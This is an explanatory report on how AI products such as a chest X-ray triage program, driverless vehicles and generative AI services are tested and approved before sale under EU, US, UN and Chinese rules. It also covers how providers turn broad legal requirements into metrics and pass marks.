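# Testing AI products for safety before they go on the market

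## What pre-market testing of AI products is

Pre-market testing checks, by measurement and trial, whether a product meets its safety requirements before anyone may sell or release it. Kettles, drugs and cars go through it, and so do a growing number of products that contain artificial intelligence, such as software that reads medical scans, systems that steer vehicles, and the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their own products.

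In this invented example, a company has built a program that analyses chest X-rays. Radiologists in many hospitals read X-rays in the order they arrive, so the image of a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind a dozen routine checks. The program estimates whether each new image shows something urgent and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every image and writes every report. Hospitals already use real programs like this, and the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes their use for head scans, chest X-rays and suspected strokes.

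A program that sorts X-rays by urgency can do harm by delaying the cases it misses, even though a doctor sees every image in the end. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of the queue at a Hamburg university hospital, based on the timings of 1,408 examinations and covering 11,000 simulated days, or about a million X-rays. Sorting by AI cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but raised the longest wait from 890 minutes to 1,178, which is nearly 20 hours. At that setting the program missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and a missed case drops behind every image the program has flagged. A more sensitive setting, which missed only 5%, raised the longest wait further, to 1,293 minutes, presumably because more false alarms went ahead of the cases it missed.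 Adding a rule that moves any image past a set waiting time to the front reduced the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5.

A company that looked only at the average would have sold this program in good faith, and a few patients with collapsed lungs would have waited longer than they would have without it.

### From a legal requirement to permission to sell

This report defines recurring legal terms as the EU's AI Act does, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 3*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change these definitions.

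The company in the example is the *provider*, the body that develops an AI product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Placing on the market* means making a product available in a market for the first time, whether it is sold or given away. Pre-market testing happens before then. A supervised trial in a working hospital can also happen before then, because the Act does not treat this as placing on the market if the provider meets certain conditions.

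The *intended purpose* of a product is the use, users and conditions the provider says it is made for. Testers measure the product against this purpose. Under the Act, it covers promotional material as well as the instructions, so a brochure that promises help with lung cancer makes lung cancer part of what the provider has to test. Performance on one finding is a poor guide to performance on another. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine X-rays on which an AI program and the radiologist's report disagreed. On those X-rays, the program had caught 87% of the cases of fluid around the lung but only 29% of the cases of a widened space between the lungs.

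Bringing an AI product to market involves several steps, starting with a legal requirement, which is usually broad. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety legislation. Among other duties, it requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A requirement like "accuracy" is too broad to test directly, so a technical standard has to define characteristics that a laboratory can measure and a method for measuring them. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US standards agency NIST, give the example of a water pipe. The standard might set the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a way of testing a sample, but let the manufacturer choose the metal.

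The product then takes the test itself, in which it must reach a *pass mark*, a measured result. In an invented example, the X-ray program might have to flag at least 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs and keep no patient's image waiting longer than it would have in an unsorted queue. The provider or the standard sets the mark before the test, because anyone who sets it afterwards can always choose one that the product has reached.

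After a product is tested, someone must judge whether the test was suitable and whether its results show that the product meets the requirement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, divides that judgement into a review of the evidence, a decision, and an "attestation", the formal statement that the product has met the requirement. The whole procedure is called conformity assessment, and a product can fail it. If the product passes, the provider may place it on the market, either at once or after an authority has given its own approval.

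EU law also lets a provider show that its product meets a legal requirement by following a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The provider then gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities take the product to meet the requirement unless someone shows otherwise. This gives companies more predictability, but it places a heavy responsibility on whoever writes the standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. The pot could meet the standard and still be dangerous. Similarly, a standard for X-ray queues that covered the average wait but not the longest would have failed to catch the Hamburg problem.

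### Who does the checking

The links are similar from one product to the next, but the people who hold them differ, and four arrangements are common.

Under self-declaration, the provider tests the product, judges the results and signs a statement that the product complies. ISO/IEC count a consultant's work as the provider's own activity if the provider controls the consultant. The provider may also base the declaration on a report from an outside laboratory. According to Carnahan and Phelps, self-declaration generally suits products whose failure would have minor consequences, or markets with real penalties for false declarations and an effective way to remove bad products from sale. The penalties and removals matter because nobody else has to review the evidence before the first sale.

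An independent body may do the checking instead, in which case its statement is called a certification. In the EU, the bodies that a member state has designated for this work are called *notified bodies*. ANSI, the American standards institute, considers third-party testing appropriate where the risks of non-compliance are high, among other cases. The European standards organisations expect to use an existing standard for high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report, identifies the general standard that already governs bodies certifying ordinary products as the preferred basis. Independence here means that the provider has no control or authority over the body, though the provider is usually the paying customer.

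Some products need a regulator's authorization before anyone can lawfully sell them. In the United States, many medical devices need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration. The regulator seldom runs the tests itself. It reviews what the provider submits, asks for more if the evidence is weak, and then grants or refuses authorization.

Testing by voluntary agreement is the newest of the four and is used mostly for general-purpose models. A developer agrees to let a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a model before release. The testers may be very good and the developer may act on what they find, but the developer can release the model whatever they conclude, because no permission depends on the result.

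The X-ray program could fall under any of the first three, depending on the country and on what the provider claims for it.

### Testing, inspection, audit and monitoring

In the technical sense, testing a product means determining one or more of its characteristics by following a set procedure. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers almost any kind of checking. To test the X-ray program, a tester runs it on images for which the right answers are known and counts its correct and incorrect answers.

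Inspection relies more on an expert's judgement. An inspector might examine how a hospital has installed the program, and whether a radiologist can see at a glance that an image has moved up the queue and why. Auditors examine records and ways of working. An auditor of the X-ray company would check, for instance, whether the developers had access to the test images while building the program, which would make a good score worthless. A test alone may never reveal that access, but testing is still needed alongside an audit to measure how many collapsed lungs the program misses.

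Monitoring begins once the product is on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider must collect and review experience from actual use so that it notices when something needs correcting. Monitoring can catch faults too rare for any affordable test to find, but real patients encounter them first. The division between pre-market testing and monitoring is not strict, because trials in real use can take place before sale, sometimes in a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited programme under a regulator's supervision.

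### Why AI is harder to test than a kettle

These testing systems developed around manufactured goods. Software is easier to test in one respect, because every copy of a given version is identical, while a kettle factory can produce a bad batch. But AI products fit these systems badly in three other respects.

One difference is that nobody writes down in full how an AI product should behave. An engineer who wants a kettle to switch off when the water boils fits a part that does this, and can explain the part to an examiner. The X-ray program has no such part for detecting collapsed lungs. Its developers gather thousands of X-rays with diagnoses attached, and training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the diagnoses. The developers then have to find out which features of an image the output depends on.

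An AI product can get a respectable overall score in testing and still do badly on the cases that matter most. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays, and most of the collapsed lungs in the usual image collections already have one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) reported that a detector did far worse on patients without a drain, who are still untreated and most at risk. It scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guesswork. A *held-out test set*, data that the provider keeps out of development to get an unbiased measure, does not expose this fault by itself. In the test portion of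 one widely used American collection, 1,692 of the 2,665 images of collapsed lungs show a drain, so good results on those images can raise the overall score and hide poor results on the rest.

The count comes from Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, who tested a newer model, trained on both X-rays and medical text, for the same weakness. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. Newer models may well be better, though the evidence is shaky. Another program had supplied the drain labels for the images without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers inspected five images by eye, they found that three labelled as having no drain did have one. Such errors make the measurement less reliable, and a provider using the same labels would have the same problem.

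Results also depend on the setting. X-ray programs have had very different results in England and Singapore. Woznitza and colleagues ran a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, with 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care services. On randomly chosen days, the AI program moved suspicious images up the queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without the sorting, and lung cancer was not diagnosed significantly sooner. The researchers think this is likely because the hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the next steps. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean turnaround at a Singapore hospital fell from 876 minutes to 82.

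The two studies are not directly comparable. In Singapore the software also helped to draft the reports, eight radiologists read the same 1,054 images a second time after a break, and timing began when the radiologist started work, not when the patient had the X-ray. Testing such a program before sale is difficult because the outcome also depends on staffing, other software and the patient's next appointment, which are not part of the product. The images vary as well. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Rafferty and Rajan, who compared models across four large X-ray collections and found no design that performed consistently on data from a new source.

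The last difficulty is that the product can change after it is tested. A kettle changes only by wearing out, but the provider of the X-ray program will issue updates, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for products that keep adapting after release. A test result applies to the version tested. Sridharan and colleagues, for example, published results in August 2026 for version 3.1.5.0 of a commercial X-ray reader, using images from the winter of 2023–24, and a hospital that buys the product now may receive a later version. Some regulators will authorise a plan of future changes in advance, which helps with changes the provider can foresee. Other changes come from outside the company. The X-ray program might draft its reports with another firm's *general-purpose model*, which is a model that can do many different tasks. If that firm alters or replaces the model, which it may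 do on its own schedule, the provider's test results describe a combination that no longer exists.

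## Which rules apply and who decides that a product may be sold

A provider needs to know the legal route before it designs a test, because the route determines what the test has to show and who judges the result. The route depends mostly on the product's intended purpose. A program that looks for collapsed lungs is a medical device in both the EU and the United States, but one that sorts hospital invoices needs no approval in either. The country matters nearly as much. A European authority has to approve a new car model before its maker can sell it, while in the United States the maker certifies the car itself.

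### Whether a product is high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, so a provider first checks whether its product falls under a ban. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material and systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator not built for these purposes can still fall under the bans if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Its provider therefore has good reason to test the safeguards before release, although the generator may never face a conformity assessment.

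Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the Act. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a system to become high-risk. Its authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks whether the organisations that do these assessments are competent.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. Programs that rank job applicants are on the list, for example. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its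 reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to a national authority on request.

The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through existing product law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third party to assess the product. If the law lets the manufacturer assess the product alone, the AI system is not high-risk under this rule, whatever it does. Jacobs and colleagues argue that borrowing the risk classes of product law takes too little account of the risks specific to AI. They finished the article before the July amendment, but the amendment kept the mechanism they criticise.

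The amendment did change the meaning of "safety component". Under the old wording, a component counted if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new wording keeps both criteria but adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control no longer qualifies.

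A hypothetical lift has two AI systems. One watches the doorway and stops the doors from closing on a passenger, which makes it a safety component. The other learns when crowds arrive and sends empty cars to the lobby to improve efficiency. But the amended Article 6 also covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if it would otherwise be exempt. If a fault in the crowd software could move a car while its doors were open, that software would be a safety component too. The narrowing is therefore smaller than it looks, and a provider cannot rely on its own product description but has to work out what happens when the system's output is wrong, late or missing.

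The amendment also removes products that need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as harmless radio interference.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess their own systems for every use in Annex III except biometrics. This procedure is called internal control, and no notified body takes part. Software for grading exams, ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers can therefore reach the EU market without any outside examination. The European Commission has the power to require notified bodies for these uses later.

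The rule is stricter for biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, a notified body must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. This is a public body that normally checks products already on sale.

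For a product that already has its own law, the provider follows the procedure in that law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure. Most of these laws draw on eight common EU procedures, labelled A to H, which involve outside bodies to varying degrees. Medical devices have their own procedures. The July amendment adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system. It also applies the parts of the Act that let a notified body demand more evidence and require it to run suitable tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

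Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A product can therefore be classed as high-risk because the law covering it calls for outside assessment, and still be sold without that assessment.

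A provider that needs a notified body should ask whether that body is authorised to assess AI. Bodies that already work under a product law may assess compliance with the AI requirements for now if an authority has checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Section B of Annex I covers vehicles, aircraft and, since July, machinery. The Act's own conformity procedures do not apply to these products. Instead, each sector's rules are meant to include the Act's requirements, and for machinery the Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well. If this became law, the X-ray program would no longer follow the route described here.

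These duties can fall on a company that did not build the system. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, becomes the provider and has to show that the system complies. Under the amended Article 25, the original developer must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that plans to adapt a general chatbot for screening job applicants should look for such a statement first, because the developer may have no duty to help it test the system.

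### The AI Office's pre-market tests

The amendment makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, responsible for the pre-sale tests and conformity assessments of certain high-risk systems that need third-party assessment (Article 75(1e)). These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

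The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the testing to a notified body rather than to the Office, and the provider pays that body directly. A provider of a biometric system may ordinarily choose any notified body, but here the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. This reduces the conflict of interest that arises when a provider chooses the examiner it pays.

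Few systems will take this path at first. The AI Office's authority over systems built on a company's own model excludes products covered by the laws in Annex I, and under Article 43, every use in Annex III except biometrics goes through internal control. This leaves mostly biometric software, such as a tool for reading emotions in market research built on the company's own model. The new duty does not require anyone to test the general-purpose model itself before release. The duty could cover many more systems if the Commission decided that recruitment or credit systems also needed a notified body.

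### When the EU duties apply

Lawmakers postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The date these duties start to apply now depends on why a system is classed as high-risk.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining parts of the Act, except the high-risk requirements |
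| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products and safety components under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 43 itself is not among the postponed provisions, but it has little to act on until the classification rules and requirements apply.

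If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model by the relevant date, it can keep selling that product without a new assessment under the Act, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the requirements apply. The rule suits a lift, which may stay in production unchanged for years, better than a program that its provider retrains every few months.

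### Medical software in the United States

Software that analyses medical images for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under US law. The Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes by risk. Its public classification database lists known device types, their classes and any exemptions from review. A provider searches the database for a type with the same intended use as its product, and the result usually indicates one of three routes to market.

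Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The provider chooses a *predicate*, a similar device already lawfully on the US market, and tries to show that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the FDA asks whether the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and whether the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. If it is satisfied, the FDA *clears* the device.

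The 510(k) route is quick because the agency compares a new product with one it has already accepted, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and small differences can add up over many clearances until a new product differs considerably from the last one tested in a clinical trial. Researchers have looked for signs of this in recall rates.

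The De Novo route is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The provider must show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks and that suitable controls can provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type of device and specifies the controls, which often include particular performance tests. The first company therefore has to argue for what counts as adequate evidence, and the result applies to later devices of the same type. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. That decision created a type for software that helps to triage medical images, and later products, including some for collapsed lungs, could then use 510(k).

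Premarket approval is for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The provider has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, using evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical studies, rather than a comparison with a predicate. The class of a technology can change as regulators gain experience. The FDA gave premarket approval to the first programs for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in the late 1990s, and in 2020 it moved that kind of software to class II, where 510(k) is enough.

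### Vehicles

In the EU, a manufacturer must obtain type-approval for its vehicles. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses a vehicle type against the rules. Once the type is approved, the manufacturer may sell vehicles that match it. For automated driving, the EU's base regulation of 2022 combines tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

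Driverless vehicles have been eligible for EU approval since 2022, but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows approval in unlimited numbers for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In one test, testers place an object in the car's path at several positions, such as behind a curve or just beyond the foot of a ramp, and the car has to stop in front of it.

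The authority sets the criteria for passing that test and can ask for extra scenarios. But the test object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and, oddly, the manufacturer specifies how small that is. A careful authority would want to know whether the specified size would cover a crawling child.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which deal mainly with equipment and crash protection and include little on how well software drives. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can buy and test vehicles once they are on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. States may require their own permits. California, for example, requires one permit to test driverless cars on public roads and another to deploy them.

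### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, countries adopted global rules for automated driving in two parallel texts. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other is a "global technical regulation" under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 agreement, were among the 13 countries that voted for the second text.

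Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, starts a six-month period for objections, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a wait of roughly one month. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. CTV News counts 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote in which more than half of the parties took part. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, will not be bound by it.

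To get approval, a manufacturer will have to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and an audited system for managing safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must keep reporting on the vehicle's performance after it is sold.

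The texts set no fixed score for a manufacturer to reach. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them explained at a meeting in March that they depend more on safety management, monitoring and the "safety case" than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. This approach is sound because no practical list of scenarios could cover everything a car might meet, but it leaves much to the judgment of the authority that reads the argument.

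Mutual recognition makes that judgement more important, because one authority's approval allows a product to be sold in every country that applies the regulation. The Swiss delegate asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in the receiving countries, and the British delegate replied that it covered only those that grant approvals. A lenient or inexperienced authority could therefore accept a weak safety case on behalf of all these countries. The countries are drafting common guidance on interpreting the rules, which should help if authorities follow it closely.

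The US vote does not commit the country to requiring approval before sale. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, countries may implement the text under the 1998 Agreement through either type-approval or self-certification. An American manufacturer might one day have to prepare the same safety case as a European one, but judge for itself whether that case is adequate.

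### China's assessment and filing of generative AI

In China, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing before opening a generative AI service to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Interim measures have required this since August 2023. Officials interpret the condition broadly, so it includes ordinary public chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally, without offering it to the public in mainland China, does not need to file.

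The provider, or an assessor it hires, examines the training data and tests the model's answers against a national standard that sets numerical criteria. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and political content that the state forbids, so "security" here means much more than protection from injury. The provider submits the report, with material such as its test questions and lists of blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office reviews the file and can try out the service itself before passing the case to the national regulator, which decides. A company that builds an application on a model another firm has already filed usually goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

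In practice, filing works as a licence rather than a notification, because officials can send an application back and the provider is expected to wait for a filing number before launching the service.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who tests | Who decides | Without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Annex III uses except biometrics | Provider | Provider | No lawful sale; authorities can fine the provider and withdraw the system |
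| EU: biometrics without full use of standards | Provider; notified body if not satisfied | Notified body, or an authority for police and migration uses | No certificate and no lawful sale |
| EU: systems under Article 75(1e) | Provider and a notified body | Notified body acting for the Commission | No lawful sale |
| EU: medical devices that need a notified body | Provider; notified body if not satisfied | Notified body | No certificate and no lawful sale |
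| EU: vehicles | Manufacturer and approval authority or its technical service | Approval authority | No type-approval and no ordinary sale |
| US: 510(k), De Novo, premarket approval | Provider | FDA | No lawful sale; the provider can submit new evidence or try another route |
| US: vehicles | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | No lawful sale if the vehicle fails a federal standard, but enforcement comes afterwards |
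| China: public generative AI services | Provider or hired assessor; officials may also test | Cyberspace Administration | The service should not open, and officials can suspend it |

The X-ray program from the previous section is a medical device in the EU because it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis and treatment. The EU's medical device rules normally put such a program in a class that a notified body must assess, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. One notified body can assess both sets of requirements together. If the company sells the program before 2 August 2028, the program needs only the medical device assessment until the company significantly changes the design.

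If emergency departments use the program, it may also fall under Annex III, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Under the July amendment, a company whose product falls under both annexes follows the procedure for medical devices. The amendment doesn't specify which start date applies, however. The Annex III requirements start in December 2027, eight months before those for medical devices, so a cautious company would plan for the earlier date.

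In the United States, the company would first look at the type that the FDA created for ContaCT. The definition fits closely because it covers software that helps prioritise images without removing any case from the queue. The company would choose a cleared program for collapsed lungs as its predicate and apply for 510(k) clearance. It would have to keep its claims within the definition, which excludes software that marks a location on the image. If the program outlined the suspected collapse, it would fall under another type, with different predicates and tests. If it had a feature with no suitable predicate, perhaps drafting reports, the company might have to apply through De Novo instead.

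Clearance would not resolve the Hamburg problem, because companies seeking clearance for triage software typically report how many cases the program catches, how many false alarms it raises and how fast it sends an alert, but not how long patients wait when the program misses their case.

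## Turning a safety requirement into a test with a pass mark

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to test a high-risk system before placing it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of collapsed lungs that a program catches. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may go wrong, since no AI system is right every time. "Prior defined" means that the provider sets both the metrics and the thresholds before it sees any results.

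Article 9 contains no numbers and requires only that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be "judged to be acceptable". Article 15 is just as open, requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that technical skill alone cannot settle what such phrases require, because choosing a measure and a pass mark also means deciding which errors matter and who bears them. Their example is a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but most of their reasoning also applies to the X-ray program. The pass marks given below for the X-ray program are invented.

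### Listing the harms and fixing the conditions of use

The provider starts with the harms, because each one needs its own measure. If the X-ray program misses a collapsed lung, that patient drops behind everyone it has flagged. If it raises too many false alarms, it delays the patients it hasn't flagged, some of whom have other urgent conditions. Radiologists may also read an unflagged image less carefully than they used to.

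Article 9 extends the list of risks to foreseeable misuse and requires the provider to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. For example, an understaffed hospital might leave unflagged images unread for days, or a program built for adults' X-rays might be run on children's because both arrive in the same queue. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not cover a shortage of CT scanners.

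Next the provider specifies the intended purpose and operating conditions, which determine what images belong in the test. "Flags collapsed lungs" is too loose because it includes patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated with a chest drain. A better version would be "flags untreated collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults, taken on fixed or portable machines, in hospitals where a radiologist reads every image". The test then needs images from both kinds of machine and few or no patients with drains. It doesn't show whether the product is safe in a hospital where unflagged images go unread, and the instructions should warn buyers of this.

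### Choosing a measure for each harm

The obvious measure, the percentage of right answers, is often the worst. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma". If 10 of every 1,000 X-rays show an untreated collapsed lung, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The Act does not use "accuracy" in this statistical sense. In its request for standards, the Commission explained the word as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for.

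*Sensitivity*, the share of urgent cases that the program catches, is a better measure for missed cases. But a program that flags every image has a sensitivity of 100% and leaves the queue in its original order, so the test also needs a limit on false alarms.

There are two common ways to measure false alarms. Suppose a program checks 1,000 images, 10 of which show a collapsed lung. It catches 9 of the 10 and also flags 99 of the other 990. Its false-alarm rate, the share of images without a collapsed lung that it flags, is 10%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is only one in 12. Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the provider filled half the test set with collapsed lungs, the same program would have a precision of 90%. A limit on the false-alarm rate is harder to meet just by changing the mix of images, though hospitals will also want to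 know what precision to expect in their own queue.

Some providers combine false alarms and missed cases into one score. This makes it easier to set a pass mark but harder for an outsider to see which error the provider cared about more. A provider could instead state how many false alarms equal one missed case, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this puts a patient's death and a hospital's efficiency on one scale, which some people reject on ethical grounds. A provider that sets a strict limit on one error and a loose limit on the other is still expressing a preference, but outsiders can see it.

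The provider also has to set the program's cut-off before the test. These programs typically give each image a score and flag those above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. A provider that can still change it after seeing the results can pick one that passes.

Neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate measures waiting time. In the Hamburg simulation, the program would have failed a sensitivity mark of 85% at the setting that missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and passed at the setting that missed 5%. But the longest wait was nearly two hours longer at the setting that passed. A company working only towards the sensitivity mark would have chosen that setting. Waiting time needs its own measure, which the provider can get by simulating the queue.

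### Choosing the comparison and setting the mark

A pass mark can be a fixed level, or it can be set relative to current practice or an existing product. The right comparison depends on the product's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups has to do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, or sorts patients by urgency, a lower level may be enough. A pass mark of "as good as a human" is still ambiguous, because the human could be an average doctor or the best one.

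For missed cases, the X-ray company chooses a fixed pass mark and must show that sensitivity exceeds 85%. Missing up to 15% of collapsed lungs would be alarming in a radiologist's final reports, but it is defensible in a sorting program as long as a radiologist at the hospital still reads every image.

The natural comparison for waiting times is current practice, an unsorted queue. The mark suggested in the first section, that no patient's image should wait longer than it would have in an unsorted queue, is impossible to meet because moving one image forward always moves another back. Even a mark that covered only collapsed lungs would have ruled out the best arrangement in Hamburg, which sorted the images but moved any that had waited too long to the front. For patients with collapsed lungs, it more than halved the average wait but raised the longest by 10%. A provider that accepts this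 has decided that a shorter wait for most patients justifies a longer one for a few, and it should record that decision. A limit of 15% above the longest wait in the unsorted queue would allow this arrangement but exclude plain sorting, which raised the longest wait by 32%. The provider must also fix how many days to simulate, because the longest wait tends to increase with the length of the simulation.

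Comparing a new product with an existing one is convenient if a good one exists, but it can let standards slip. If each new program is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth could be ten points less sensitive than the original. Requiring a fixed minimum sensitivity as well prevents this.

A requirement to show that sensitivity exceeds 85% is stricter than a requirement to score 85% on the test. A program whose true sensitivity is 80% would still, by luck, catch at least 86 of the 100 collapsed lungs in a test about 8% of the time. To pass, a program therefore has to score far enough above 85% that luck is an unlikely explanation, and how far depends on the number of cases in the test.

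The overall mark can also hide a group of patients for whom the program works badly. In the American collection described earlier, about 63% of the test images of collapsed lungs show a chest drain. A program that caught 95% of the cases with drains and only 70% of those without would score about 86% on these images. Restricting the test to untreated patients fixes this problem, but similar gaps may exist between men and women, age groups, or types of X-ray machine.

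The Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom they intend the system to be used. Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough, because a program can perform acceptably for women and for black patients but badly for black women. The provider should name the groups in advance and set a minimum accuracy for each. A limit on the gap in accuracy between groups is a weaker safeguard by itself, because a provider can meet it by making the program worse for the group it served best. Each extra group requires more test cases, so the provider has to choose the groups where it has some reason to expect a difference.

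The X-ray company might end up with these criteria:

| Harm | Measure | Comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Sensitivity for untreated collapsed lungs | Fixed level | Shown to exceed 85% |
| False alarms | Share of non-urgent images flagged | Fixed level | Shown to be below 10% |
| Long waits after a miss | Longest wait for a collapsed lung in a simulated queue | Unsorted queue | At most 15% longer |
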